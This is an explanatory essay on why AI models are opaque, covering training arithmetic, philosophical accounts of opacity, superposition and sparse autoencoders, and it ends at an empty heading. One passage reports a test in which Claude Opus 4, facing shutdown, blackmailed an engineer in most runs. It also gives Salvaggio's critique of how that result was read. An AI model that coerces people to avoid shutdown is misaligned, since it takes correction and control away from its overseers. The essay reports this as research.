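# The opacity of AI models' reasoning

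## What developers know about a model, and what they do not

An AI model is opaque to a person who does not know the facts about its workings that would explain its output. Most discussion of this opacity concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text by doing arithmetic on an enormous set of stored numbers. Their developers can inspect every one of those numbers, but as Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, even computer scientists struggle to understand why an AI system produces a certain output for a given input. Doctors and biologists already use AI outputs to diagnose diseases and predict the shapes of proteins, so it matters whether anyone can explain how those outputs were produced.

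### How a model calculates, and where its numbers come from

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For OpenAI's models, a token averages about three quarters of a word, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives.

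Units called neurons do much of the calculation inside a layer. The name comes from an analogy with the brain, but a neuron here is only a short calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing any negative number with zero. If the incoming numbers are 0.5, −1 and 2, and the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the neuron passes on 0.3. If the middle weight is raised to 0.9, the total falls to −0.3 and the neuron passes on zero. Another kind of step, called attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next.

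The weights are numbers that stay fixed while the model answers. The activations, such as the 0.3 above, are numbers the model computes as it processes each input, and they change with every prompt.

Nobody types in the weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them by a procedure called gradient descent. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and a formula turns the quality of the prediction into a single number, the loss. The usual formula is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Calculus then yields, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and the software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

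new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

The software repeats this over a huge amount of text. In later rounds of training, which work by reward, the model produces whole answers, people or programs score them, and the software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In Mounk and Bau's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, describes training in general as strengthening the connections when the answer is right, weakening them when it is wrong, and repeating this billions of times. The procedure never requires anyone to decide what a given weight is for.

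### The complete record

By the end of training, developers know a great deal about a model. They chose the architecture (the number and arrangement of the layers), assembled the data and wrote the formula for the loss. They have every weight and can read every activation for any input. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, a 2015 paper, already gave much the same list of what was known about the networks of its day: all the connections, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and every training example.

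Developers lack an account of what the learned numbers compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives examples in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. When a model summarises a financial document, he writes, its makers do not know precisely why it uses certain words rather than others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake when it is usually accurate. He compares making a model to growing a plant. The gardener picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes a similar distinction: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

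Some arithmetic shows how large the record of a single answer is. Producing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active weight. ("Active" because many current models divide their weights into groups and use only some of the groups for each token.) Take a model with 50 billion active weights and an answer of 500 tokens, a little under 400 words:

2 × 50,000,000,000 × 500 = 50,000,000,000,000

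That is 50 trillion operations, not counting those needed to read the question. The model's size is realistic, since the French developer Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion active weights, out of 1.05 trillion in all, for its Mistral Large 4. A person who checked one operation per second without stopping would need about 1.6 million years to check the whole answer. Researchers can inspect any of these operations, though in practice they save only the activations they care about and recompute the rest when needed.

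None of the 50 trillion comes with an explanation, which is the main difference from ordinary software. When a food-delivery app offers to add a tip for the driver, to use one of Amodei's examples, an engineer can trace the offer to a line of code that a programmer wrote for that purpose. Tracing a model's output leads instead to weights, and each weight has its value only because that value helped to lower the loss or raise the reward.

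Researchers can record a neural network's computation without being able to explain it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make this point in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, a paper addressed to neuroscientists. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. After training, researchers also have all the weights and can inspect anything the network computes, which amounts to a complete description. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

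They think the missing ingredient is brevity. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for a player never to lose, and someone who knows the three rules understands how to play. For the board game Go nobody has found a comparable set. A trained Go network plays superbly, and its weights are a full statement of how it plays, but people have no short version to hold in their heads. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that for many tasks no short version exists, because the world the network learned from is full of particulars. (Their example is what an adult knows about balloons: rubber or foil, often in the hands of children or clowns, red in a famous song.)

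That conjecture is about compressing a whole network. An explanation of one answer might need only a small part of the network, and researchers can test whether they can find that part.

### Changing a number and running the model again

To test how a model works, researchers change an activation or an input, rerun the model and see what changes in the output. Neuroscientists can do this only crudely in a living brain. In a discussion with Mounk, Bau says that recording a handful of neurons in a mouse can take five years, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals from a network within minutes. The difficulty is sifting those signals, which Bau reduces to two questions: what information do the activations contain, and what does the network use it for? Observation may answer the first question, but the second requires intervention, because a network can contain information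 that doesn't affect its answer.

Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations in Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. They artificially strengthened it to create a version they called Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the pattern influences what the model writes, but it does not show how the influence travels through the later layers.

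OpenAI's researchers explained a much simpler behaviour more fully. In the programming language Python, a piece of text must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers trained small models in which they forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then cut away everything that a model did not need for choosing the closing mark. In the tiny part that remained, two neurons in an early layer turn the opening mark into one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for its type. A later attention step finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. This part could do the task on its own. When the researchers kept the rest of the model and deleted only this part's few connections, the model failed.

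That is a full explanation, short enough to state and confirmed by experiment. But it explains something a novice programmer does without thinking, in a model built to be easy to read. OpenAI says large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in these small models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper behind the work, reports that it is still a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model readable. Mistral's model uses roughly a thousand times as many weights for every token.

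### The ghost in the machine

People sometimes call AI behaviour that nobody can explain "the ghost in the machine". The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) coined the phrase as an insult in *Descartes' myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*. He was attacking what he called the official doctrine about minds, which he traced chiefly to Descartes. It holds that a person has a body, which exists in space and which anyone can observe, and a mind, which is not in space and which only its owner can observe. Ryle called this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine" and held that it was false in principle.

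He thought it rested on a category mistake, which means treating a thing as if it belonged to the wrong logical type. His best-known illustration is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The visitor expects one more building, but the University is just the way everything he has already seen is organised.

Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase "the ghost in the machine" to attack the doctrine that mind and body are separate, but the modern use drops that criticism. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, for example, calls AI systems "alien minds" and "the ghost in the machine that you encounter daily". The description is partly apt. A user who sees only a chatbot's replies can observe its behaviour but must guess at what lies behind it, as everyone must with other minds according to the doctrine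 Ryle attacked. The behaviour can also surprise the people who built the system, because they did not write that behaviour themselves.

The phrase misleads about why the guessing is necessary. Ryle's ghost has no size or weight, and nobody can take it apart or test it in a laboratory. A language model, by contrast, takes up a measurable amount of computer memory, and researchers routinely take it apart. Every step from question to answer is a physical event in a chip that they can record and repeat, so no step needs a ghost to explain it.

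A better comparison is Ryle's visitor, who is shown a university's colleges and then asks where the University is. Someone who has seen all of a model's layers and weights and then asks where the reasoning happens may likewise be looking for an extra part. But Ryle says the visitor has seen the University only once he also understands how the colleges work together. Developers of large models have seen the parts but do not understand how they work together.

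### What the builders admit, and the charge of myth-making

Amodei writes that outsiders are often alarmed to learn "that we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and he thinks they are right to be. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns in training are "inscrutable to us, the model’s developers", and that the company does not understand how models do most of what they do.

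Axios's *Behind the Curtain*, a column of September 2026, states that the leading AI companies admit they do not fully understand their AI. It quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Altman was writing about the consequences of very capable AI, not about the inner workings of a model. The broader statement about what the companies admit is Axios's own wording.

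Companies also have reasons to sound awed by their products, and some critics think that admitting they don't understand them works as advertising. Eryk Salvaggio makes this case in *The Black Box Myth* (2025). (A "black box", in engineering, is a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose insides are not.) His main example is a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails which revealed that an engineer planned to shut it down and implied that he was cheating on his spouse. According to Salvaggio, the set-up left two options, blackmail or acceptance, and 84% of the resulting texts described blackmail. News reports then referred to the black box, as though some hidden moral reasoning had taken place. Salvaggio finds the result unmysterious, because language models associate words according to patterns in their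 training data, and a model given the opening of a blackmail story will tend to continue it.

Salvaggio's argument is a sound warning against reading a character into the output, but it is an incomplete explanation. It accounts for why blackmail was a likely continuation, but not for what differed in the computation the 16% of the time that the model wrote something else, or which detail of the emails determined the outcome. Salvaggio grants that "We don’t know how the neural nets process all that math", and he says that Amodei, in context, was speaking accurately.

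The two sides are therefore making different claims, and both are true. Salvaggio is right that people know what sort of calculation a language model performs and how training shapes it. Amodei is right that, for most outputs, nobody can say which learned computations produced that answer instead of another. People easily conflate separate claims like these. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, James Henry (2026) describes a university event at which a physicist asked the audience who fully understands how modern AI works. The answer on the slide was that AIs are black boxes and no one does. Henry, who had come to argue that AI is *not* a black box, agreed only that no one fully understands it. He points out that anyone who has the weights can look inside, but has not finished understanding what is there. Similarly, biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons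 since the 1980s, and they still argue about what the wiring does.

Salvaggio has another complaint, which holds whatever one thinks of the myth. The companies know much of what the public does not know about these models, including the standing instructions they place ahead of a user's question, the data they trained on, and the standards by which they filtered that data. Understanding these things requires no new science, and the companies could publish them. Salvaggio calls keeping them private "just a policy decision".

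## What opacity means, and to whom a model is opaque

Before chatbots existed, philosophers worried about opaque computation in computer simulations, such as the programs that work out a future climate step by step from physical equations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the parts that matter for justifying the result. Which parts matter depends on the kind of process and partly on the person. For example, one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as essential while another finds it too trivial to count.

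The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so nobody can say whether a model is opaque without specifying both. A lending formula can be opaque to an applicant but clear to the bank employee who wrote it. A computation that nobody understands this year may be understood by someone next year. Writers on AI do not always use the word this way. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer either to a property of AI systems or to the situation of the people who deal with them, which is the sense Humphreys uses.

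He also defines a stronger condition, in which a process is essentially opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are like this, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to examine every one. A language model would easily qualify, since checking a single answer by hand would take more than a million years. The obstacle is the number of steps, though, and not their speed. Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest sum on a modern computer goes by too fast to follow, yet anyone competent can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs.

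Someone with time to check every step might still not understand the answer. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows and has verified every relevant computation in a simulation. Susan knows that a certain variable was above 1 at one step, and that at the previous step it was above 0.8 while two other variables were above 0.1. She may not realise that those earlier values are the reason for the later one, and she may not know what would have happened if one step had gone wrong.

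Beisbart also doubts that anyone can say what the "relevant elements" are. If they are large pieces, such as the state of the simulated climate on a given date, scientists can know them, because they appear in the output. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. So instead of counting elements, he proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. The people he means are scientists of average ability who have built the method and are applying it for the first time.

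On this view, understanding an outcome includes being able to work out how it would change if the set-up changed. One of Beisbart's examples is a British climate model that predicted a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Its users know the equations and the starting conditions, but they cannot work out what the model would have predicted under different assumptions about clouds, or which assumptions would have given 0.32 metres.

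They could change the assumptions and run the program again. Beisbart replies that long simulations use a great deal of computer time, and that this difficulty is enough to make them opaque. His reply is weaker for language models, where a rerun can take seconds. But a rerun gives only one more outcome, and someone who needs one for every new question has not understood the model. Being able to predict what a rerun will produce is at least the beginning of understanding.

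### Why people lack the facts, and which facts they lack

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. A company or a state may keep the system secret, people may lack the technical training to read what they are shown, or the opacity may come from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they are useful. Disclosure ends secrecy, and a course or a hired expert makes up for missing training, but neither remedy is enough when even experts with full access cannot understand the system. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell attributes this third kind of opacity to a mismatch between how machine learning works, by adjusting a very large number of quantities at once, and how people reason.

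Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and asks what skilled people may still not know about a system. They may not know the algorithm, the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. They may know the algorithm but not how the program's code carries it out. Or they may know both but not what happened on one particular run, with particular data on a particular machine. Knowing one of these things does not guarantee knowing the others. For example, when high-altitude balloons carry telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the instruments and corrupt the data, and someone who had read all the code would find nothing wrong with it.

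In a neural network, the learned algorithm is opaque. Creel notes that someone could trace an image through the layers to the network's classification and still not know how much each neuron contributed to it. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider faced this problem when they considered using neural networks to sort particle collisions. Their systems detect about 600 million collisions a second and discard all but 100. Some physicists objected because nobody would be able to reconstruct why a network had kept some collisions and discarded others.

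*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises a further distinction, drawn by the philosopher Florian Boge, between not knowing *how* a deep network learns and not knowing *what* it learns. Finding out one does not necessarily reveal the other. OpenAI's researchers discovered what their small network had learned about quotation marks, but that discovery doesn't explain why training settled on those two neurons. Conversely, an engineer could log every change to the weights during training and still not know what the finished network relies on. A similar distinction separates training explanations, which name the data or rewards that gave a model a disposition, from mechanism explanations, which describe how the finished model computed an output.

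### Five cases

The table below takes the position of an outsider who has no connection with the system's owner. "Yes" means that the outsider lacks facts for that reason or at that level. In the column on training the outsider is a layperson, and in the others an expert. (Creel's levels are meant for skilled people with access, so applying them to hidden systems stretches them a little.)

| Case | Secrecy | Lack of training | Scale and form | Algorithm | Code | Particular run |
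|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret but simple credit formula | Yes | Hardly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published decision tree with 10,000 branches | No | Hardly | Yes, for the whole tree | Yes, for the whole tree | No | No |
| Open-weight language model | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, if the expert runs it |
| The same model behind a paid interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
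| Human expert | Sometimes | Often | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for every £1,000 of income, subtracts 3 for every missed payment, and lends to anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed four payments scores 60 − 12 = 48 and gets no loan. A schoolchild could apply this formula, so it is opaque only because the lender keeps it secret. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, may be a real example. Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on work by Cynthia Rudin, describe it as proprietary but add that its documentation suggests it is not too complex to understand.

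The credit formula is a problem for Beisbart's definition, which measures opacity by how hard a method is for its builders to understand. The lender built the formula and has no difficulty understanding it, so the formula counts as transparent however little the applicant knows about it. Humphreys' definition correctly counts the formula as opaque to the applicant, because it defines opacity relative to a particular person, who can be the applicant.

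A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. If the 10,000 branches are endpoints and the tree is evenly balanced, any single decision takes at most 14 yes-or-no questions, since 14 such answers can distinguish 16,384 cases. A refused applicant can see why, and which different answer would have led elsewhere. But nobody can keep 10,000 endpoints in mind and say what sort of applicant the tree favours, so a regulator still can't tell what the lender's overall policy is. Creel makes the general point that following one path through a program does not make the whole program transparent. Beisbart rates a method by its typical applications, all of which are easy here, so his definition again misses the difficulty of understanding the whole tree.

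It seems best to define opacity relative to a person, as Humphreys does, and to emphasize explanation, as Beisbart does, whether the output to be explained is a single decision or a general pattern.

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in 1976 that programs are not black boxes, because people designed them and "we can open them up and look inside". Sudmann's *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* uses the remark as an epigraph. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight language model and look inside, but people designed the model only in part, because training set the weights. The entry for secrecy is "partly" because a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data private.

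A paying customer of the same model sees a question and an answer. The customer cannot record or change the activations, and may not see the instructions that the company placed before the question. Downloading the published copy helps only if the company is running that copy unmodified, which the customer usually cannot check. If the weights are the same in both rows of the table, all the extra opacity comes from the customer's limited access.

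Human experts are opaque too. KMWorld's *Deep learning and ignorance* reports that Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, once answered an article on the inscrutability of deep learning by saying that he doesn't know how he catches a ball either. Nobody can record every signal in a radiologist's brain, or rerun yesterday's diagnosis with one signal altered. Researchers can do both with an open-weight model, so in that respect it is less opaque than the radiologist. O'Reilly's remark is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only machines are opaque, but it doesn't make them easier to explain.

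### Randomness, unpredictability, secrecy and error

Opacity is different from randomness. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time because its software picks each token by a weighted random draw. If an engineer makes the software always take the most probable token, the model will give the same answer every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines, but the answer will be just as hard to explain. In John Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off by a few simple published rules, with no randomness, yet Beisbart notes that people find it very difficult to understand how its outcomes arise. A short program that draws a raffle winner is random, but any programmer can see exactly how it works.

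The raffle is also unpredictable without being opaque. Unpredictability and opacity often occur together. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) treats unpredictability as one of the effects of opacity, since users who don't know how a system reaches its outputs have trouble ruling out bad ones. But people can predict a lot about an opaque system from its past behavior. Anyone who has used a good chatbot can predict that it will name Paris as the capital of France, though very few could explain how it does so.

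Secrecy is one cause of opacity, and ending it makes a system transparent only when secrecy was the main cause. The lender can make its formula transparent by printing it on a leaflet. A developer who publishes a language model's weights helps researchers by giving them something to study, but they still have to work out what the weights do.

Error is a separate matter again. An opaque system can be right every time, and a published formula can have a plus sign where it needs a minus. Opacity makes errors harder to find. Scientists working on the Dark Energy Survey, which studies the expansion of the universe, ran the same calculation through two standard software packages. By comparing the results, Creel reports, they uncovered coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. (Whether people should trust a system they cannot explain is a further question, and it depends on more than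 opacity.)

### Whether trained networks are opaque in principle

A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the time, access or skill. It is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, could understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. They give several reasons why a system might be opaque in principle. The mathematics behind it may not yet be known. People may be unable to fully identify what its layers mean. It may rewrite its own program while running. And training determines part of the program, possibly without human oversight.

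Most of these reasons establish less than Wood and Rebera need. People may learn what they do not yet know. A log could record how a program rewrote itself, and a language model's weights stay fixed while it answers. The lack of human oversight in training explains why nobody understands the weights at first, but it doesn't stop anyone from investigating them later. The remaining reason, that people cannot identify what the layers mean, is the point in dispute.

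In an earlier book, which Creel discusses, Humphreys suggested that slowing a computation down enough for a person to examine every step would make it transparent. By that standard, every language model is transparent in principle, because each of its operations can be examined. Creel answers that the examination could take longer than a lifetime, and that the examiner might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result.

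A stronger case for opacity in principle starts from what people need an explanation for:

1. An explanation must be something a person can grasp.
2. The shortest accurate account of a large network's computation is too long for a person to grasp.
3. So no explanation of the network's output exists.

It would be a mistake to reject the first premise outright, because opacity concerns what people know, and an explanation that nobody can follow doesn't add to what they know. This is so even if explanations exist before anyone grasps them, as the cause of a disease exists before doctors discover it. The premise does need a generous reading of "a person", though. Teams of mathematicians divide up proofs that no single member fully understands, and Beisbart leaves open whether the one who understands might be a human and a machine working together. What people can grasp also changes. Humphreys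 accepts that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a simulation can handle today, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear, although human nature would not have changed.

The second premise is plausible for a whole model. If a model has learned a million unrelated facts, no complete description of it can be much shorter than a list of those facts. Lillicrap and Kording's suspicion about compressing networks rests on similar grounds. This argument doesn't apply to a single answer, because most of those facts have no bearing on it. Nobody has proved that the shortest account of a typical answer is long, and failing to find a short one is weak evidence that none exists. Mathematicians have shown that no general procedure can determine whether a given description is the shortest possible. A few sentences were enough to explain OpenAI's quotation-mark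 network, although the researchers had trained it to be readable.

Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion also requires the assumption that an explanation has to cover the entire computation. The word "accurate" hides this assumption because it can mean either complete or true. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody could pick out the water's turbulence or temperature. Such a tape would be a much worse explanation of why a pan of water boiled than the statement that someone heated it to 100°C at sea level. That statement is true even though it doesn't mention molecules, and it also lets us infer that the water would not have boiled at 80°C.

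A simulation's result can also be explained without the low-level details. According to Beisbart, nobody can know, in terms of wires and electrons or of individual computations, why the climate model produced 0.44 metres. Scientists can know why in terms of the simulated climate: it began in a certain state, it followed certain equations, and the program solved them well enough. By his own standard, however, scientists who know this still don't understand the result, because they can't say how it would change under other assumptions.

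An explanation of a model's output can leave out too much. "The model wrote this because training made it likely" is true of nearly everything a language model writes, so it doesn't explain any particular sentence. A useful explanation identifies something in the input or the activations that would have changed the output if it had been different. Researchers can test such a claim by changing that thing and checking whether the output changes. For example, if a lender says its system refused an applicant because of their postcode, but the system would have refused the same person at any other address, the explanation is false, however much detail the lender adds.

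Some outputs may still have no adequate short explanation. Imagine that a network weighs 10,000 clues of equal size, with 5,100 in favour of an answer and 4,900 against. Someone could remove any 100 of the favourable clues and the answer would stand, so no single clue or small group of clues decided it. If the clues fall under a few headings, such as income or age, people can still give a brief and true explanation. If they don't, the only brief explanation is that slightly more clues favoured the answer than opposed it, and anyone who wants to know which ones must read a list of 10,000. Such an output would be opaque to people even if every number were published. How common such outputs are depends on how real networks store and combine what they have learned, which researchers have to find out by examining the networks.

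## Why the numbers inside a model are hard to read

Researchers who studied a network's neurons one at a time to find out what it had stored found few that stood for a single simple thing, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts. They ran many pictures or passages through the network, collected the ones that activated a given neuron most strongly, and looked for what those had in common. A neuron that is active for every dog and for nothing else, for example, probably stands for dogs. Near the input of an image model, some neurons responded to plain things such as curves. Deeper in, there was no neuron for dogs, and many neurons responded to strange mixtures.

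### Features as directions

Researchers therefore began to look for meaning in patterns spread over several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a network of three neurons. Their activations, averaged over text about cats in many contexts, are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If each neuron is one dimension of a space, these averages are the coordinates of a point, and the direction from (0, 0, 0) to that point may stand for cats.

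Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products measures how far a new set of activations points in the same direction. A typical cat passage scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.76. A passage with activations of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.04, even though it activates the second neuron strongly. Researchers often subtract the average activations for text unrelated to cats, because otherwise the direction would include whatever all text has in common.

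A pattern like this is a feature if it represents one property or concept, as the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude did. A single neuron can also be a feature, in which case the direction runs along that neuron's axis. If most features were single neurons, researchers could read a network neuron by neuron.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known evidence that the numbers inside a model can't each be read as a single concept comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, describes a neuron in that model, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that cats and cars share no underlying feature as far as anyone can tell, and the neuron happened to get two unrelated features attached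 to it. A neuron that responds to unrelated features is called polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make a model's answers hard to trace. Neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, so a researcher can't tell from its activity alone which one the network has detected. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a significant barrier to the original project of working out InceptionV1's computation neuron by neuron.

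The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. If each neuron represented one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, far fewer than the world contains.

### Fitting three features into two neurons

Suppose a network has to represent cats, cars and boats with only two neurons, which for simplicity can have negative activations. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1 and space the arrows 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. The cat arrow is (1, 0), the car arrow is (−0.5, 0.87) and the boat arrow is (−0.5, −0.87). A later part of the network reads out each feature by multiplying and adding, as before.

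| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readouts for cat, car, boat | With negatives cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the picture contains only a cat, the overlap between the arrows produces false readings of −0.5 for the car and the boat. Setting negative numbers to zero, as many neurons do, removes both false readings and leaves the correct one for the cat. When the picture contains a cat and a car, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the cat and the car each read at half their true strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel out, so the activations are the same as for an empty picture.

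Neither neuron has a single meaning. Neuron 1 has the same activation, −0.5, for a car and a boat. If its activation is 0.5, the picture could show a cat with a car, a cat with a boat, or a faint cat alone. Neuron 2 has an activation of 0.87 for a car, with or without a cat. A person has to look at both neurons to tell what is in the picture.

This scheme works well only if the features are rarely active together. Suppose each one appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others. Among pictures that contain any of them, about 1% contain more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, that share is 57%, and the network would often confuse them. Packing in more features also increases the confusion. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, two neurons represent five concepts, and activating "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple". If the five arrows are evenly spaced, each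 overlaps its neighbours by +0.31. Cutting off negatives then no longer removes every false reading, so the network must first subtract a little from each readout.

Real networks have room for far more features. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/64, so a network can store many more than 4,096 features if few are active at once. Overlapping features still interfere with each other. As a result, in small artificial networks, the most common and important features get their own neurons while rarer ones share, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023).

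Superposition could produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways, the simplest of which needs only two neurons and two features. One feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other (0.71, −0.71). Neuron 1 responds equally to both, so it looks polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so each feature can be read without interference from the other, and the network stores no more features than it has neurons.

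### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on activations recorded from the first. It works in three steps:

1. Encode. The autoencoder multiplies the activations by learned weights to get a score for each of a large number of units, usually several times more than there are activations.
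2. Cut. It sets negative scores to zero, so that most units end up inactive.
3. Reconstruct. Each unit has its own direction. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its unit's activation and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activations.

The published code of *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, for example, turns 4,096 activations from one layer of a language model into 16,384 units and back again. Training adjusts the weights and directions to lower a loss with two parts. In its standard form, it is:

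loss = (sum of squared differences between original and reconstructed activations) + λ × (sum of the units' activations)

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few units. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the weight of the second part. The directions must also stay at a fixed length, because training could otherwise lower the second part by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate.

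The second part is needed because an autoencoder with more units than neurons can reconstruct the same activations in many ways. In the example above, the picture of a cat is the point (1, 0). An autoencoder with the three correct directions can rebuild it from unit activations of 1, 0 and 0, or from 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, since equal amounts of all three directions cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, but their activations add up to 1 and 2.5, so the penalty favours the first, in which only the cat unit is active.

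Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method on a very small language model with a single layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), they broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons scored the features as far easier to interpret. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied the same method to the model with the cat and car neuron and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

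Despite these successes, the autoencoder has serious faults, the worst of which is probably reconstruction error. Some of this error comes from the loss itself, because the penalty pushes every feature's activation below its correct value. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the cat unit's activation is 0.95 instead of the correct 1.

In large models, the reconstruction error makes predictions much worse. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when the best autoencoders of the time replaced the activations at one point in a language model with their reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth as much computation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that converting the error to an equivalent amount of computation is difficult but that the claim seemed true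 to him. He still guessed that autoencoders could be useful. Newer ones may do better, but the kind of information they lose is what matters. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

The results also depend on how many units the researcher chooses. An autoencoder with more units may split one feature into several, for example by replacing a unit for cats with separate units for kittens, tabbies and cats in advertisements. Both sets of features can be accurate, but the number a researcher reports depends partly on the autoencoder. Astral Codex Ten adds that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that features often turned out to be vaguer than their labels. A feature for "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical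 connection to God. Autoencoders can even find readable-looking features in networks with random weights. By 2025 many researchers no longer hoped that this technique would be enough on its own.

### The claim that networks are already clean

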